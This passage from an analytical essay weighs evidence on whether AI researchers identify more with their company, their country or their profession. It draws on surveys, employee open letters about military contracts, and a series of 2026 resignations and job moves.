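Field and colleagues' evidence on Chinese companies comes from one professor at a Chinese university, who called the companies "very application oriented" and said that "they just want to use AI to make some money", not to take over the world. The professor also said that people in China who read about an intelligence explosion on the social network Weibo think it is years away. Field and colleagues call their international comparisons speculative.

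The remark is consistent with Chan's testimony. Both may be true of most Chinese companies but don't fit DeepSeek. An academic outside those companies also has to infer their motives, much as an American academic would have to infer OpenAI's.

Studies of "AI nationalism", a term that the investor Ian Hogarth coined in a 2018 essay, have so far provided more evidence about leaders than about engineers. Leach studied it in public testimony to the US Senate, where company witnesses speak for their employers. Angela Li's project on "socialist AI", described by UCHRI, is based on in-depth interviews with political and corporate figures in China. Li finds them ambivalent about the West. They embrace AI and consider fast progress in it essential to reaching parity with Western countries, but they present the Chinese version as different. They see the competition as national while admiring their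 rival, which resembles Liang's view in 2024 that China should learn to contribute original work.

afraw's newsletter article *Topology of "China AI"* recounts a conversation with an engineer, called only H, who leads an open-source project at one of China's largest technology companies. H scrolls through X in the morning, debates on the forum LessWrong, drives a Chinese electric car to work, and uses English at work more than he did as a student in California. He belongs to a Chinese company, a Chinese industry and an international community of programmers. An engineer who chooses to meet American technology writers is not typical, but his example shows that someone can identify with both a country and a profession in daily life. The two conflict only when something forces a choice, such as an export ban or a military contract.

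### What employees can say

Company staff may not feel free to answer surveys honestly. A researcher who doubts the chief executive's speeches about China has little to gain by saying so, and a researcher from China may risk more by doing it. Field and colleagues told participants that they were speaking for themselves and not for their employers, let them skip questions and review their quotations, and replaced names and employers with general descriptions. Even so, an appendix names one student's university. Because a handful of companies employ most of the relevant people, a cautious employee might reasonably decide not to rely on these protections. Most of those invited declined or didn't reply, and the study can't show what they would have said.

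The answers could make staff look more or less loyal to their company than they are. Some may repeat the company's description because it is safe, which would overstate their loyalty. People with complaints may also be keener to talk to an outsider, so the sample could understate the loyalty of the staff as a whole. Former employees can speak more freely in some ways, but they are probably less loyal than those who stayed.

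The questionnaire in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of computer science students in Canada and the United States, contains a partial solution. Students chose among four statements about working for companies with military contracts, ranging from having no concern to refusing to apply to any such company. They then chose the statement that best described most other job-seeking graduates. People are sometimes more candid about their peers than about themselves, although they can also badly misjudge their peers. A similar pair of questions would suit the staff of AI developers. An employee who wouldn't admit to doubting that the company is racing China might still say that most of the team doubts it.

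## What researchers do: letters, resignations and changes of employer

A researcher who signs a public letter or quits a job risks more than one who answers an anonymous survey, so these acts can show which loyalties people will take risks for. But people who sign letters are self-selected and may not represent other researchers, and those who quit usually have several reasons, so the act alone rarely shows which loyalty motivated it.

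### Project Maven, 2018

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees, nearly 5 percent of its parent company's staff, signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked Sundar Pichai to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build technology for warfare. About a dozen people resigned. Google let the contract lapse and adopted a list of forbidden uses, which it later dropped.

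The signatories appealed partly to loyalty to Google. They argued that Maven would damage the company's brand and its ability to recruit, and reminded Pichai of the old motto "Don't be evil". Employees who protest against their executives can still identify strongly with the company.

Google's managers seem to have responded to Maven by restricting how employees communicate. One person told Fortune (2026) that managers "started to crack down on internal communication", closing many internal mailing lists and the company's internal social network. "It is harder to organize internally now," she said. If fewer Google employees sign letters today, it may be because they object less, or just because they have fewer places to organise.

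### Staff of OpenAI and Google back a competitor

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons while also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*, they urged their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and keep refusing to let the military use the companies' models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

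The employees thought the Pentagon was exploiting the rivalry between the companies. "They're trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in," they wrote (quoted in Reece 2026). A company that refuses alone loses the contract and prevents nothing, because its competitor accepts. If each company knew that the other would refuse, it could refuse without losing the contract to its competitor. The employees hoped that a public list of names would remove the fear by showing where people at both companies stood. But their executives would make the decision, and the employees could not speak for them.

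The list of signatories grew quickly. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February. A day later there were 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), and by 10 March Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900. Signatories had to be current employees but could keep their names off the public list, and at first only about half allowed theirs to appear.

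Google's parent company has roughly 190,000 employees, so the 573 signers were about 0.3 percent of its staff, a far smaller share than signed the Maven letter in 2018. OpenAI had a few thousand employees, so its 93 signers were perhaps 2 percent. The comparison with 2018 is a little unfair, because most of Google's staff don't work on AI and the count covers only the first few days.

More than 100 people working on AI at Google also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same two limits on its Gemini models, The Decoder reports. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued the government, he and more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI filed an amicus brief, a statement to the court from people who are not parties to the case. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Jeff Dean, Google Chief Scientist, and other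 AI researchers* (2026) notes that they signed in their personal capacities, not on behalf of their employers.

#### Were their reasons professional, patriotic or ethical?

The letter gives mainly ethical reasons, but it objects to domestic mass surveillance and not to mass surveillance of people outside the United States. Someone who put humanity before country would presumably have asked for more. However, the signatories wanted the companies to take the same position, which gave them a tactical reason to copy Anthropic's two limits exactly, so the wording doesn't show how far their own objections went.

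In the brief, the employees also made a patriotic argument, warning that punishing a leading American AI company would harm the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness" (quoted in Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*). That phrase combines all three ways of describing AI competition. But the signatories were trying to persuade a judge, and the government had called Anthropic a danger to national security, so the nation's strength was an obvious thing to appeal to. The argument is therefore rather weak evidence of why they signed.

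Their other arguments were professional. According to OnMSFT, they called the designation "improper and arbitrary", said it would have serious consequences for "our industry", and pointed out that developers often put technical and contractual limits on their systems to prevent misuse. They also argued that the Pentagon had other options if it disliked Anthropic's terms. The most obvious was to buy from another supplier, possibly OpenAI or Google.

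Self-interest may partly explain why the signatories supported Anthropic, since a government that can blacklist Anthropic over its contract terms can do the same to Google. But if they had cared only about their own company's success, they would have welcomed the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, because it removed a competitor. Instead they defended that competitor in court and asked their own employers to give up business. This is the closest thing to a real-life test of whether AI researchers put their company first, and at least these people did not. It doesn't show whether they acted out of loyalty to their profession or to their country, because they believed that supporting Anthropic served both.

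#### What followed

The letter did not achieve its main aim. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the controversy. Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI* quotes her as saying she had "deep respect for Sam and the team" and was proud of what they had built, which suggests that she still identified with the company.

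By May, Google had a Pentagon deal as well. A Google DeepMind researcher told Fortune that an open letter to Google's management against military uses had gathered about a thousand signatures, and that some colleagues felt the deal clashed with DeepMind's values. Anthropic won in court, at least at first, but on grounds of retaliation and free speech, so the employees' argument about American competitiveness doesn't seem to have decided the case.

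The employees who protested against Maven were trying to stop one company from doing something it could easily do without. In 2026 the Pentagon could choose among several suppliers, and a competitor would replace any company that refused. The signatories understood this problem, but a letter could not solve it.

### Yao Shunyu's objection to "adversarial nation"

The clearest case of a researcher objecting to the national frame itself is that of Yao Shunyu, a physicist who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and worked on its Claude models. He resigned on 19 September 2025 and started at Google DeepMind ten days later. (He is not the Yao Shunyu who works at Tencent, as Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics) (姚顺宇)* (2026) points out.)

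In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributes about 40 percent of his decision to leave Anthropic to the company's "anti-china statements", especially a recent announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". He describes the other 60 percent as "more complicated" and says he can't explain most of it because it involves internal information.

He also thought that "most of the people at anthropic" would disagree with the statement. That is one person's impression, but he had worked there for a year, and a survey of AI companies would do well to ask employees for such judgements about their colleagues. If he is right, Anthropic's policy papers are a poor guide to what its researchers think about China.

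He moved between American-owned companies, from one that describes AI as a contest of political systems to one that more often describes it as science. Their policies aren't clearly different, since Hassabis has reportedly supported limits on chip sales to China. Elsewhere in the post, the researcher compares AI research to the study of heat in the seventeenth century, when people ran useful experiments without a good theory. He adds that he didn't want a single laboratory to shape all his knowledge, particularly now that people doing core research no longer publish papers. These reasons fit a scientist who identifies mainly with his profession and found it hard to work for a company that called his country of origin an enemy.

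### The autumn 2026 resignations

In July 2026, staff of the leading developers asked the American government to support "an international effort" to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller laboratories. Within a week, Willison (2026) counted 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

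More people signed this letter than the one about the Pentagon, but signing it was probably easier. A junior researcher takes little risk by signing what the chief executive has signed, and the letter asked the government to act without asking any company to give anything up. It showed that staff of rival companies agreed about the danger of the competition among them, but it was still unclear whether any of them would give something up over it.

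#### Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had left Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, in a post viewed more than 115 million times. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he wrote that OpenAI's staff had not taken in "the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no competitor would be as careful.

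Coxon appealed to humanity's interest rather than a company's or a country's. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he was leaving the industry altogether. It stresses that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they face, rather than fake.

Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he left Anthropic after four months, giving up the first shares that employees receive after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. This counters the charge that talk of extinction is a way to advertise the product. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so in theory he could profit from damage to Anthropic, but he had criticised OpenAI more harshly.

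In the same interview he gave a rare description of how people inside a developer use the commercial and national frames. He said it sometimes felt as if there was "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped to justify pushing ahead. On this account, fear of either rival supports the same decision. The word "paranoia" implies that the fear is exaggerated but sincere. He had just accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and he could have called its fear of China a pretense, but he didn't. This somewhat supports the view that Anthropic's executives mean what they say about China, although four months is a short time and he may have been describing colleagues rather than executives.

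Anthropic's staff answered before the company did. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Both men agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at Anthropic, so they disagreed, at least in practice, about what a researcher should do about it. People who remain at a developer may therefore still be troubled by what it does.

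*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk rose sharply in the days after Coxon's resignation, and that the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. The resignation can't account for all of this, because the July letter came first and Pachocki had already written in favour of slower development two days before Coxon resigned.

#### Joe Benton and David Robinson

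Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and explained his decision two weeks later in a post on 11 September, *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He describes former colleagues who feel trapped. They fear that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they carry on. This is the developers' own argument for racing, applied to one person's job. Benton chose to work on making the companies' progress visible to outsiders, because he doubts that governments will restrain a technology they can't see. He blames competition between companies for their neglect of safety and doesn't mention China.

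David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years at the company. He wrote in the Atlantic on 3 October that he was "among the longest-tenured employees", and he called the company's culture "broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, improving its guardrails after it finds problems, and that this "guarantees periodic failures", which get bigger as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to take the kind of care that nuclear power stations do, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

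OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. This hardly answers Robinson's argument, since a company that works by trial and error is always improving its measures, usually after something has gone wrong. He was asking for standards that another profession already has, and his argument would apply to OpenAI even if it had no competitors at home or in China.

#### Yoshua Bengio's appeal

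On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, asked safety-minded researchers to leave the leading companies. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) addresses "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He was relying on professional loyalty, since a student's link to a teacher in this field can outlast several jobs.

Bengio describes two arguments for carrying on. One is that China must not get self-improving AI before the United States. The other is that each American company must get there before the others because only it will behave morally. He rejects both, saying that neither country nor any of the companies is prepared to build AI safely. This answers anyone who thinks victory by the right side would be safe. It works less well against Amodei, who claims only that a careful developer is less dangerous than the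 alternatives. To answer him, Bengio would have to show that departures slow the race or make it safer.

Resignations might make a company's practices worse if the people who leave are the ones most likely to object from inside. Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information that the public lacks. But Amodei says companies improve their practices when recruits turn them down over safety. If so, resignations should have the same effect, and a company that lost many researchers at once would notice very quickly. At OpenAI, talk of quitting was reportedly enough to end the "countries plan".

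Bengio openly says that he has an interest in the outcome. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit developer in Montreal that needs the same researchers. The Canadian and German governments have committed more than $200 million to it. He writes that LawZero is "running our own race" against catastrophic loss of control.

### Why most staff say nothing in public

Only a small minority of the people who work for these companies signed even the most popular letter. The lack of a signature doesn't show that someone supports their executives, or that they disagree but are afraid to say so.

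Some researchers can't speak freely. Yao could not give most of his reasons even after he had left. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice in 2024 after journalists revealed it. Weeks later, former employees warned in a public letter that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns (The Verge, *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*). In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, they may make colleagues more cautious about speaking.

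Employees who hold shares have another reason to stay silent. Coxon was unusual in leaving before his Anthropic shares vested, and Mills presumes that researchers who had quit other companies over safety left after theirs had. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, so many employees had a lot to lose from bad publicity. Holding valuable shares may also lead employees to believe in the company more sincerely.

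Others may think protest is useless. Coxon told Time, in a passage that Bengio quotes, that there was an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues, who accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Such people would sign nothing and stay in their jobs, so from outside they would look the same as contented employees.

### Moves between companies and countries

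Leading researchers change employers often enough that strong loyalty to one company seems uncommon. In one week of June 2026, Google DeepMind lost two of its best-known scientists to different competitors, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, announced that he was joining OpenAI. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of the team at his start-up. Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, said he was joining Anthropic.

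A move like Shazeer's is evidence against loyalty to a company, but it is consistent with loyalty to either a country or science. An American patriot has no reason to prefer Google to OpenAI, and a scientist will go wherever the research is best. Researchers may also move for more computing power, better pay or old friends. Outsiders can't always tell whether a person chose to leave. Tech Brew (2026) reports that when two founders of Elon Musk's company xAI left in February 2026, they posted friendly farewells, while Musk implied that the decision had been his.

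The reasons people give for leaving reveal a little about how they see the competition. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week because it was introducing advertising to ChatGPT. She feared that the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She objected to the commercial contest itself, regardless of which company or country wins it.

Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack and defend machine learning systems, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025. Carlini (2025), in *Career Update*, recalls that Google Brain, which he had joined in 2018, was by far the best place for research "in an open environment". Willison, in *Career Update*, reports that after Google merged it into DeepMind, Carlini became frustrated by obstacles to publishing his work. Carlini argued that no single organisation could make AI safe, so researchers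 had to discuss their work with one another. His reasons were scientific, but they don't show that Anthropic is generally more open than Google. Yao, who worked on Anthropic's main models, complained that nobody in core research publishes any more. A company may well let a security researcher publish while keeping its training methods secret.

Researchers also move between American and Chinese developers. Wu Yonghui, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, left in February 2025 to head research at ByteDance's Seed laboratory, and Alibaba reportedly hired Hao Zhou from Google DeepMind to work on its Qwen models (CNBC, 2026). Yang Zhilin worked at Meta and Google Brain before he founded Moonshot. These are individual cases that made the news, so they don't show how many researchers move in each direction or how many stay.

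Ambition explains Wu's and Yang's moves at least as well as patriotism does, because Wu gained the top research post at his new laboratory and Yang gained a company of his own. Such moves might still suggest national loyalty, because a researcher who joins a Chinese developer usually has fewer advanced chips to work with. For many others, family and visas will matter more, as the 2019 survey suggested, and a person who leaves over a visa may have wanted to stay.
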